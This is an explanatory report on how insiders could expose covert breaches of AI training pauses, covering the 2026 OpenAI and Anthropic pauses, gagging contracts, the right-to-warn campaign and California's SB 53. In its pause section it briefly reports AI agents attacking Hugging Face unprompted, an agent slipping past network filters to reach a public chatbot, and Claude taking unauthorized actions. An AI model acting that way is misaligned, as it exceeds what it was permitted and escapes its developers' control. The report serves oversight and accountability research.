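# Whistleblowing at AI companies and secrecy in state programmes: how insiders could expose covert AI development

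## What would a secretly broken AI pause look like, and who would know?

An AI pause is a commitment by a company or government to stop or slow the training or improvement of the most capable AI models for a time. Suppose a company announces that it has stopped training its next model. Nearly all of its researchers do stop, but thirty carry on in a corner of a data centre the company already owns, under a project name that suggests safety testing. Customers notice nothing because the company's products run on older models. This is covert defection, which means secretly continuing work that a pause forbids while appearing to comply. The people who could expose it are the informed staff, those who know enough to recognise the breach. Here they are the thirty researchers and a handful of others, such as whoever allocates the chips and whoever approves the spending.

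All of them are insiders, meaning anyone with inside access to a project, including employees, contractors, officials, soldiers, and outside evaluators who work in the building. An insider becomes a whistleblower by reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A leak is any unauthorised disclosure to an outsider, whatever the motive, so an engineer who brags about the secret model to a friend at a rival firm has leaked but is not a whistleblower.

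Anyone who relies on a pause needs verification, a way to gain justified confidence that the other side is complying. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogued 28 candidate methods and judged that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. That ranking makes sense because little of what a pause forbids is visible from outside.

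### What a pause restricts

AI models improve through computing power, algorithms and data. Algorithms and data could still improve under a ban on new chips, so Scher argues that a lasting halt must restrict research as well as hardware. In practice, a pause can restrict three activities.

Large training runs are the most familiar activity that a pause could cover. A model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text and other data, usually for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. A pause can cover either stage or both.

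Algorithm research is the search for methods that get more ability out of the same chips. It looks like ordinary office work, with people writing code, running experiments and comparing results.

The newest activity is using models internally to improve models. AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments that go into their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. A ban on releases would not prevent this, because a company can use a new model in its own laboratory without releasing it.

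*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sketches possible rules on these activities. The simplest option is a temporary stop under which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for frontier training. Even this has gaps, because a company could stockpile training data beforehand and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Another option would let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

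### Which breaches show from outside

Chips and data centres are the only parts of AI research with much of a physical footprint. A secret new site for a large training run needs land, cooling, a lot of power and a great many chips. Outsiders have some chance of finding it through satellite images, electricity records or chip sales records.

But the thirty researchers do not need a new site. Their employer already runs data centres that draw power day and night to serve paying customers, and from outside the fence, training a forbidden model looks much like answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, an inspector has to take measurements at the chips themselves. Scher describes software that would classify a workload from its power draw and memory use, but this works only on chips that someone has already agreed to have monitored. Power and chip evidence is therefore good at revealing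 an undeclared building but poor at revealing the misuse of a declared one.

Algorithm research is even harder to detect, since many useful experiments need only a handful of chips. But ideas that work in small trials often fail in large ones, so a team must eventually run bigger tests to check its method, and those are easier to spot.

Internal use of a model leaves almost no trace outside the company's own logs. For example, the evaluation nonprofit METR used internal data and staff interviews to study progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at the company's invitation. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely, its researchers believed, because of help from AI.

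Evaluators who test models during a pause could detect secret development if a model's abilities improved more than permitted work could explain. But they need access to the model, so testing would not catch a company that kept it in the laboratory.

### The restraint that existed by December 2026

Nobody had agreed to a general halt by December 2026. There were only voluntary measures at two companies, each with its own terms, and what counts as a breach depends on those terms.

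OpenAI's pause came first. In July 2026 its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. An outsider could not have caught a breach of the two-week pause, because the public statement described it as already over. The hold on the largest run was still in force, but the company could have broken it inside its existing data centres, using the permitted smaller runs as cover.

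A second, broader stop followed a month later. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. According to the company's account, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI ended that run permanently. It also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, until it had confirmed the fix and attacked its own defences again. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as usual, as Qianlong reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so outsiders would have seen no change when the pause ended. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October, as covered in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The delay was not a breach, because the company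 had always said that the pause would end once its tests were done. But anyone relying on its September statement could have wrongly believed for 22 days that training was still paused.

Anthropic had also paused some training environments over the summer while staff installed real-time monitoring, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It too disclosed this afterwards. Then, on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety progress by then was unsatisfactory. No particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei would probably not call this a pause, since he describes pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But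 a commitment to delay training a frontier model for some weeks is a pause in the sense defined above, and a company could break it in secret.

A company would break the pause by starting its pretraining run early. Delaying that run is the most physical of the two companies' promises, and an outsider might notice a breach if the company opened a new site for it. If the run used chips already in service, only insiders would know, though there would be a fair number of them. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security and related work, and that smaller internal research continues. A secret run would need some of the same scarce specialists, and their colleagues might wonder where they had gone.

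Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make future models more able. A researcher who asked the new model to improve some training code on day three would break that promise, and nobody outside the company could see it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled both promises for the AI Futures Project. The six-week delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. These estimates come from one group's model and have wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right,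 the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay, but only insiders can check whether Anthropic keeps to it.

American AI companies would have an obvious motive to cheat because they are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei called six weeks "substantial". Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing, employee-like access and so are also insiders in the sense used above. A White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

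### Six steps from breach to exposure

Between the thirty researchers and any consequence for their employer lie six steps.

1. Someone knows. The smaller the team and the fewer the people who handle its chips and budget, the fewer candidates there are.
2. That person recognises a breach. This is harder than it sounds when the pause permits smaller-scale training or safety work. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capabilities, and an engineer who sees one piece of a project may take the official label at its word.
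3. The person decides to speak. Money, career, loyalty to colleagues and fear of prosecution weigh against it. So does doubt: perhaps the lawyers approved an exception.
4. The person finds a channel, someone who will listen and whom it is possible to reach without giving the game away.
5. The listener believes the account. A job title and a good story may not be enough against a flat denial, and the best proof, such as logs or internal messages, is what the insider is least free to take.
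6. Someone acts, by ordering an inspection, say, or by imposing a penalty or ending the agreement.

Failure at any of the six steps is enough to keep the secret. If each step had a four-in-five chance of success, given success at the step before, a breach would lead to action only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In a project with many informed staff, more than one person could start the process, but their chances of success are not independent because people who share a workplace also share its pressures.

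### Where an insider can take it

What happens after a report depends partly on who receives it. Reporting internally, to a manager, a board member or a compliance office, exposes the insider least and can work fastest when one rogue team is responsible for the breach. But if the chief executive ordered the breach, an internal report goes to the people with the most to hide. A regulator can demand documents and check them against the insider's account, but only if the law gives it authority over the matter. Legislators can call witnesses and hold hearings even if no rule was broken, but they move slowly and divide along party lines.

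An insider who goes to the press reaches everyone at once, including rival companies and foreign governments that are complying with the pause. But the insider has little control over what happens next, and may have broken a contract or a law by talking. Resigning publicly is more cautious. A senior researcher who leaves with a statement of concern tells the world that something is wrong without revealing the secret, so outsiders have to guess the details.

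The most drastic route is to defect and take the evidence to another state. If the pause is an agreement between governments, that state may have the strongest reason to care about a breach and the means to respond. But the insider has to give up their home country, whose government will probably call the defection espionage.

Each of these routes depends on an insider coming forward. Inspectors could instead interview staff. The AI Futures Project suggests that, if penalties were harsh enough, interviews combined with whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how companies divide their computing power. An interview gives staff a way to report what they know. To hide it, they would have to lie rather than just stay silent, which some people find much harder.

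### The company and the state programme

The same thirty researchers could work for a private company or in a state programme. At a company, employment contracts and ordinary workplace law govern what they may say. A state programme handles classified information, which a government has formally restricted and which it can be a crime to disclose without authorisation. The two settings are likely to differ at all six steps. A state can divide the work into compartments, each open only to people it has individually admitted, so fewer people may know about the work and fewer still may see enough to recognise a breach. A company employee who speaks out may risk their shares and career, while a state employee may risk prison. The company employee can at least try regulators and reporters, but the state employee may lawfully be able to tell only a few officials with the right clearance, some of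 them in the same government. State employees could also find it harder to be believed, since a government can refuse to confirm or deny anything and can withhold the proof. If the claim is believed, a state can fine a company or shut its data centres, whereas a state that has broken a treaty answers mainly to other states. Some differences may make a state programme easier to expose. A large one can have many more people in it than a company's secret team, and foreign intelligence services have more reason to look for it.

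## How did AI companies keep employees quiet, and what has the right-to-warn campaign changed?

AI companies rely mainly on contracts and pay to keep employees quiet, since they cannot imprison them for talking. People who work on AI models typically sign a confidentiality agreement, which covers their employer's non-public information. Some also sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise the company even if they use only public facts. Until May 2024, OpenAI backed its non-disparagement agreement with an equity clawback, a term that lets a company cancel or take back shares or share-like units an employee has already earned.

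### How OpenAI's exit terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in Profit Participation Units, a share-like claim on future profits, and for many people the units were worth more than their salary. Units vest as an employee works the required time, and most people in the technology industry then regard them as theirs. But under the paperwork for new OpenAI employees, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose even their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue a former employer over past events. Few new hires seem to have given this requirement much thought.

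OpenAI employees saw the full exit agreement only when they were leaving, and it covered much more than lawsuits. Piper (2024) revealed its terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published on the news site Vox. The agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

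OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide whether to sign. In at least two cases, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to find a lawyer, a company representative insisted on the deadline. When another asked for two more weeks, the company reminded them that not signing could affect their equity.

One former employee refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. In a tender offer, a private company lets staff sell their holdings to investors or back to the company. OpenAI's units had no open market, so anyone excluded from every tender offer would still own them but might never be able to turn them into money.

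The legal documents of the company that held employees' equity let OpenAI cancel all the vested units of anyone it dismissed and gave it sole discretion over who could sell. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed those documents in April 2023. He later apologised and said he had not known about the cancellation provision, but Gizmodo reported that the leaked papers suggested he had. Another executive told staff that the provision dated from 2019.

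A court probably would not have upheld all of these terms. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned. The company could have replied that the units had depended on a release from the start. Still, a new hire who read the words "general release" would hardly have expected a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on them, but most departing employees had already signed.

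### What refusing could cost

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked losing at nearly $2 million. He said this was about 85% of his family's net worth.

The expected cost of refusing is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose Kokotajlo had thought there was a 30% chance that OpenAI would cancel his units. Suppose also that, if it did not, there was a 50% chance that it would keep him out of tender offers, and that this would halve what the units were worth to him. These probabilities are invented, but they give:

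0.3 × $2 million + 0.7 × 0.5 × $1 million = $950,000

If he had thought the company was mostly bluffing, and put the two probabilities at 5% and 10%, the answer would have been $195,000. The result therefore depended heavily on his guess about how OpenAI would behave. That was hard to guess because people who had signed the agreement were banned from mentioning it, so later leavers could learn little from their experience.

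The expected loss in dollars also understates the harm to someone whose wealth is mostly in one place. A common assumption is that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. If the units were worth $2 million and made up 85% of the family's wealth, the family had about $2.35 million and would have had about $350,000 without them. On that assumption, a fifty-fifty chance of losing the units is as bad as a certain loss of about $1.4 million, although the expected loss is $1 million.

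In the end Kokotajlo lost nothing. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for OpenAI's retreat and say the law offered him little protection. OpenAI has said it never took back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but it is also what we would expect if the threat of losing equity kept employees quiet.

### What happened after the exposure

Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, a day after the first Vox story. Within a week OpenAI had promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released them from their promises not to criticise it. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI said only that former staff had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price as everyone else, and that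 it did not expect this to change.

It was still hard to tell who had been bound by non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, listed former employees in influential jobs who might be bound, and was corrected as people came forward. Several said they had never signed such an agreement. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR and one of the best-placed outside evaluators of OpenAI's models, said OpenAI had recently released her from a promise not to disparage the company.

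Anonymous OpenAI employees then wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, on 1 July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting securities violations and required them to tell the company about contacts with regulators. According to Nicodemus, in the trade publication Compliance Week, they also alleged that staff had to waive any payments they could be entitled to as whistleblowers.

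The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that a company silenced anyone, because the wording of a contract can by itself be a violation. The employees cited a 2021 order against the brokerage Guggenheim Securities, which paid a penalty of about $209,000. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 in a case about employment agreements and exit releases.

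Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. An engineer who knew that OpenAI was secretly breaking a pause could use it if the company had misled investors about the pause. This is plausible, because a company raising money has reason to reassure investors about safety. If the company had misled only the public, the rule might not help. It would not cover a call to a newspaper in either case.

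In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the company, too, had routinely put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The co-founder said that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity and had begun removing them in June. The co-founder also said that the company would not enforce existing clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could disclose them, so a former employee might reasonably have kept quiet about having signed.

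### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, between OpenAI's retreat and the SEC complaint, thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All four of the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The right to warn is the demand that AI companies let their staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not secure it, because that law mainly protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

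1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
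4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first, but they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public until then.

An insider who reveals that a developer is breaking a pause would almost certainly reveal confidential information, so it matters which confidential information counts as a trade secret. Saunders, who signed the right-to-warn letter, treats trade secrets in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as information about how a system works that would help a competitor copy it. Saunders counts internal discussions and much information about safety measures as merely confidential. By that definition, an insider could disclose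 that a forbidden training run was under way, and even who had approved it, without revealing a trade secret. A company would probably define trade secrets more broadly, because its rivals would want to know what it is training.

### What the companies have adopted

OpenAI has made the strongest written commitments. In October 2024 it became the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, which it revised in January 2026. In the current version, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are always free to report concerns to an outside authority, such as Congress, the SEC or the California attorney general, without notifying the company. Staff can also use an anonymous reporting line, and OpenAI says it cannot see the data that would identify them. Together with the end of the exit clauses, the policy meets most of the first principle and much of the second. It falls short because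 anonymous reports go to OpenAI's own compliance team, which decides whether to pass them to a board committee.

The policy falls well short of the last two principles. It lists media leaks as misconduct, alongside fraud and theft. The policy's EU appendix recognises that EU law sometimes protects public disclosure, for instance when an earlier report led to no action, but staff elsewhere get no equivalent promise.

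If one of the thirty researchers in a secret training project reported it under this policy, the response would depend on how the compliance team classified the report. Intentional violation of a company safety policy counts as misconduct, so an investigator would gather documents, interview people and normally give an update within 30 days. But the team might instead classify the report as an "AI safety concern", which gets a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. That review is meant to determine whether the right decision-makers made the decision with enough information. A secret run that the chief executive ordered after a full briefing could meet that standard.

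Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025), which supports insiders at AI companies, pointed out that the policy does not cover all violations of law or other misconduct. In November 2026, Anthropic promised a six-week training delay and a 14-day wait. If it has not written these into the Responsible Scaling Policy, an employee who saw the company break them might have no claim to protection under the published whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, records that Anthropic described further protections in a survey response, including some for external reporting, but employees could rely more on a published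 rule.

Google DeepMind acted only in autumn 2026, under pressure. Many of its British staff had signed contracts that banned them for life from criticising Google. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left over the company's military work, spoke out anyway. She told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that she had always been prepared to be fired but that being sued by Google was a different kind of risk. Her colleagues checked their contracts and found similar clauses, and dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

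In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google has also removed the post-employment restriction from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged. Some staff want the company to delete the old clauses too. One of them, quoted in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), argued that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate. Google says that employees can raise safety concerns through internal channels, but these fall short of the independent, verifiably anonymous process in the second principle.

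Meta and xAI are harder to assess because they have published less. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from December 2025, counted Anthropic as only the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, which left Google, Meta and xAI without a published one. A month later, The Information suggested that OpenAI's revision might push other companies to follow. Meta and xAI may have decent internal procedures, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a policy they cannot read. California's SB 53, which the next section covers, now requires large AI developers to provide some whistleblower protections, regardless of their views on the right-to-warn letter.

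The campaign has had the most success with its first principle, on criticism, and far less with its fourth, on confidential information. That is a problem for policing a pause. A former employee can now call OpenAI reckless without endangering their vested shares, but reporting that the company is still training a model would mean disclosing confidential information.

### Which promises are enforceable

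Employees who never signed a non-disparagement clause are safest, because the company has no clause to enforce. New hires at Google DeepMind are now in this position once they leave. Former OpenAI staff who received a written release are nearly as safe, since they could show it to a judge if the company sued.

Google's assurance to people with old contracts is weaker. If Google went back on it, a former employee could argue in court that they had relied on the executive's statement, and might well win, but they would have to pay the legal costs. New management could also be less generous. Google's reluctance to amend the contracts bothers staff because the change would cost Google very little.

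Promises of no retaliation are weaker still unless a statute backs them. AIWI explains that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning that either side can end the job at any time for almost any reason. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who first reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people who report anything start inside, so this figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going outside, but it does show that a friendly internal policy does not guarantee protection.

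OpenAI's statement that staff may go to outside authorities is more reliable, largely because the law already protects many such reports. Rule 21F-17, for example, would apply to a report to the SEC about securities fraud even if OpenAI withdrew its policy.

### Are these contracts a private version of secrecy law?

OpenAI's old terms arguably did for the company what secrecy law does for a state. They lasted for life, barred signers from revealing that the terms existed, and carried a penalty large enough to frighten most people into signing. The comparison is closest for an employee with a mortgage and nearly all their wealth in company units. It is weaker on almost every other point, as the table shows for the United States.

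| | Company contract | State secrecy law |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Loss of job or equity, damages, legal costs | Up to ten years in prison for each count under the main section of the Espionage Act |
| Duration | Whatever the contract specifies; for life in OpenAI's old terms | Usually for as long as the information remains classified, including after the job ends |
| Who enforces it | The company, in a civil court or through its control of pay | Public prosecutors, with police powers to investigate |
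| Who can void it | A court can refuse to enforce it, a regulator can penalise it, and the company can drop it | The government can declassify the information; courts rarely overrule it |
| Can someone just pay? | Often, if they can afford the loss | No |

The last two rows matter most. OpenAI dropped its terms within about a week of their becoming public, because it had recruits and customers to think about and a weak legal case. Publicity puts much less pressure on a government to abandon a secrecy law, and can even lead it to enforce the law more strictly.

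A contract can also make speaking out a financial loss, and people differ in how much they are willing to lose. Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of his family's wealth. Someone who had sold $10 million of shares in earlier tender offers could make the same choice and still be rich. AI companies have made a number of their early employees wealthy, so the longest-serving employees, who may know the most, can be the hardest to threaten with money. Wealth doesn't weaken the threat of prison in the same way, because a rich person has no more years to lose than a poor one.

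A company can, however, ask a court for an injunction ordering someone to stop talking, and anyone who defies it can go to jail for contempt. Most employees are also neither rich nor unusually brave, so a contract may be enough to deter them. A company that wants to hide something only needs its contracts to silence the few people who know about it, but if thirty employees know, all thirty have to stay quiet.

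### What companies can still use

Even if every AI company adopted the first principle, four tools would remain.

The most basic tool for keeping employees quiet is the confidentiality agreement. Unlike a ban on criticism, it has an obvious legitimate use, and even the right-to-warn signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. An employee who tells a reporter about a secret training run has probably broken such an agreement. The company can sue, but it might hesitate because a lawsuit would help confirm the story.

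Trade-secret law is more frightening. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can seek an injunction and damages, and a court can award up to twice those damages in addition if the person acted wilfully and maliciously. The Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company that breaks a voluntary promise to pause may have broken no law, so an insider who took the evidence to an official might not be immune. If a statute required the pause, the immunity would easily cover the same disclosure.

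Trade-secret theft can also be a crime, with a sentence of up to ten years. In ordinary commercial cases, prosecutors have to prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically. That should exclude an engineer who only warns a regulator, but one who takes internal files and then accepts a job at a rival faces more risk. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

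A company can dismiss an employee without going to court. However, a whistleblower lawyer quoted by Whistleblower Network News says that about 45 states, including California, make public-policy exceptions to at-will employment. He thinks these should cover a valid concern about a catastrophic AI risk. But the employee has to show why the company fired them, and the employer can usually point to another reason. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety employees in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The employees said the company was retaliating against them.

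Dismissal also triggers the fourth tool, the loss of unvested shares. The May 2024 scandal was about pay that employees had already earned, whereas unvested shares are a reward for staying. A company can normally cancel them when someone leaves, without a special clause or any mention of non-disparagement. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Quartz. An employee who received that much each year under a four-year grant and was fired halfway through would lose $3 million, more than Kokotajlo had at stake.

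Even vested shares can keep people cautious while they remain hard to sell. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity was still locked up, and that he worried about what would happen to it because it was a "huge proportion" of his net worth. As far as the interview shows, nobody had threatened him, but anyone in his position has a reason not to annoy the company that controls when they can sell. A company planning to break a pause could exploit this by staffing its secret team with people who have a lot of unvested stock and little money elsewhere.

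## Which laws protect an AI company employee who reports a broken pause?

A whistleblower statute can stop a company from using these tools against an employee, but only if it covers the employee, what they report and whom they report it to. An engineer who reports a covered matter to someone the statute doesn't recognise as a recipient may have no protection.

In December 2026, no federal law protected AI company staff simply for warning of danger. For most of them, the best protection came from California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in any industry who report a violation of law. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, gave AI developers new legal duties, so their staff have more violations to report. It also gave some safety staff a right to report dangers even when no law has been broken.

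### The general law: section 1102.5

Under section 1102.5, a California employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute or regulation. The employee can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The law also protects an employee whose belief was reasonable at the time but turns out to be wrong, such as an engineer who reports a forbidden training run and later learns that a regulator had quietly approved an exception.

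An employer that retaliates owes damages and a civil penalty of $10,000, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide to California employment law. Employees who win can also recover their legal fees. In January 2022 the California Supreme Court confirmed that an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. Under an older federal test, the employee would have had to show that the employer's explanation was a pretext, which is difficult when the employer holds most of the documents.

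Section 1102.5 covers only reports of legal violations. Before 2026, hardly any law governed how a company trained a model, so an engineer who saw a reckless or dishonest training run might have had nothing illegal to report.

### What SB 53 made illegal

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

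A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. Frontier developers of any size may not make such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek.

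Because these duties are law, any California employee, from a head of safety to the person who schedules jobs on the chips, can report a breach under section 1102.5. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's major success. It is probably the most useful part of SB 53 for policing a pause, because the people who notice a secret run may well work outside the safety team.

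The $1 million penalty is small, at 0.2% of the revenue that qualifies a developer as "large", and legislators had cut it from $10 million. It would do little to deter a company that believed a secret run would put it ahead of its rivals, though the company might worry more about the publicity.

### Which companies does it cover?

In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer. That count is out of date. METR (2026), in a comparison updated in July, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that American state laws and the EU's AI Act govern, but did not match each company to each law. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as subject to a newer Illinois law that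 uses the same two thresholds as California's.

OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore almost certainly large frontier developers by now. Google clearly passes the revenue test, and xAI can count its affiliates' revenue towards it. Meta easily passes it too, but whether Meta is a large frontier developer also depends on how much computing power it has used on a single model.

Companies do not have to publish that figure, and SB 53 does not require California to keep a public list. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), one choice California still faces in implementing the law is which companies it should cover. Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that file disclosure statements there, which should help staff find out whether their employer is covered.

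### Who can report a danger that breaks no law?

SB 53's whistleblower section protects reports about more than violations of law, but it covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model using deception to escape its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

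It is unclear how many people this definition includes. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the few members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. An engineer who keeps large training runs going is among the people most likely to notice a broken pause, but might well not be covered. Until a court settles the question, a cautious engineer would have to assume the narrow reading applies.

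Earlier drafts of the bill protected all employees, contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traced the narrower coverage to amendments made in the first week of September 2025, just before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, telling the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them unfairly, and that the companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

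This is a better argument against leaks to the press than against reports to officials. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. A stronger defence of the limit is that safety staff can better judge catastrophic risk, so their reports should be better informed, but employees don't need that expertise to see that a training run has restarted.

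### How bad must the danger be?

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also do one of these things:

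- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lawful activity of the federal government does not count.

Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a crystal ball to show that a risk was this large. The Institute for Law & AI similarly objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either.

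As worded, SB 53 covers reports of foreseeable risks, so it can protect employees before any harm has occurred. The newspaper also reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm, which the wording does not support. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm, determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. The employee also needs only reasonable cause, not proof. Still, nobody can calculate whether a half-trained model might injure 51 people, and an employee who is unsure whether the law applies may keep quiet.

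A resumed training run would rarely meet the threshold just because it broke a pause. The employee would have to connect the run to a particular danger. For example, if a company paused because its models had escaped from test environments, then restarted before fixing the problem, its reasons for pausing would support the employee's case.

### Why the press and contractors are left out

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list does not include the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, although any employee can report a violation of law to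 that office under section 1102.5.

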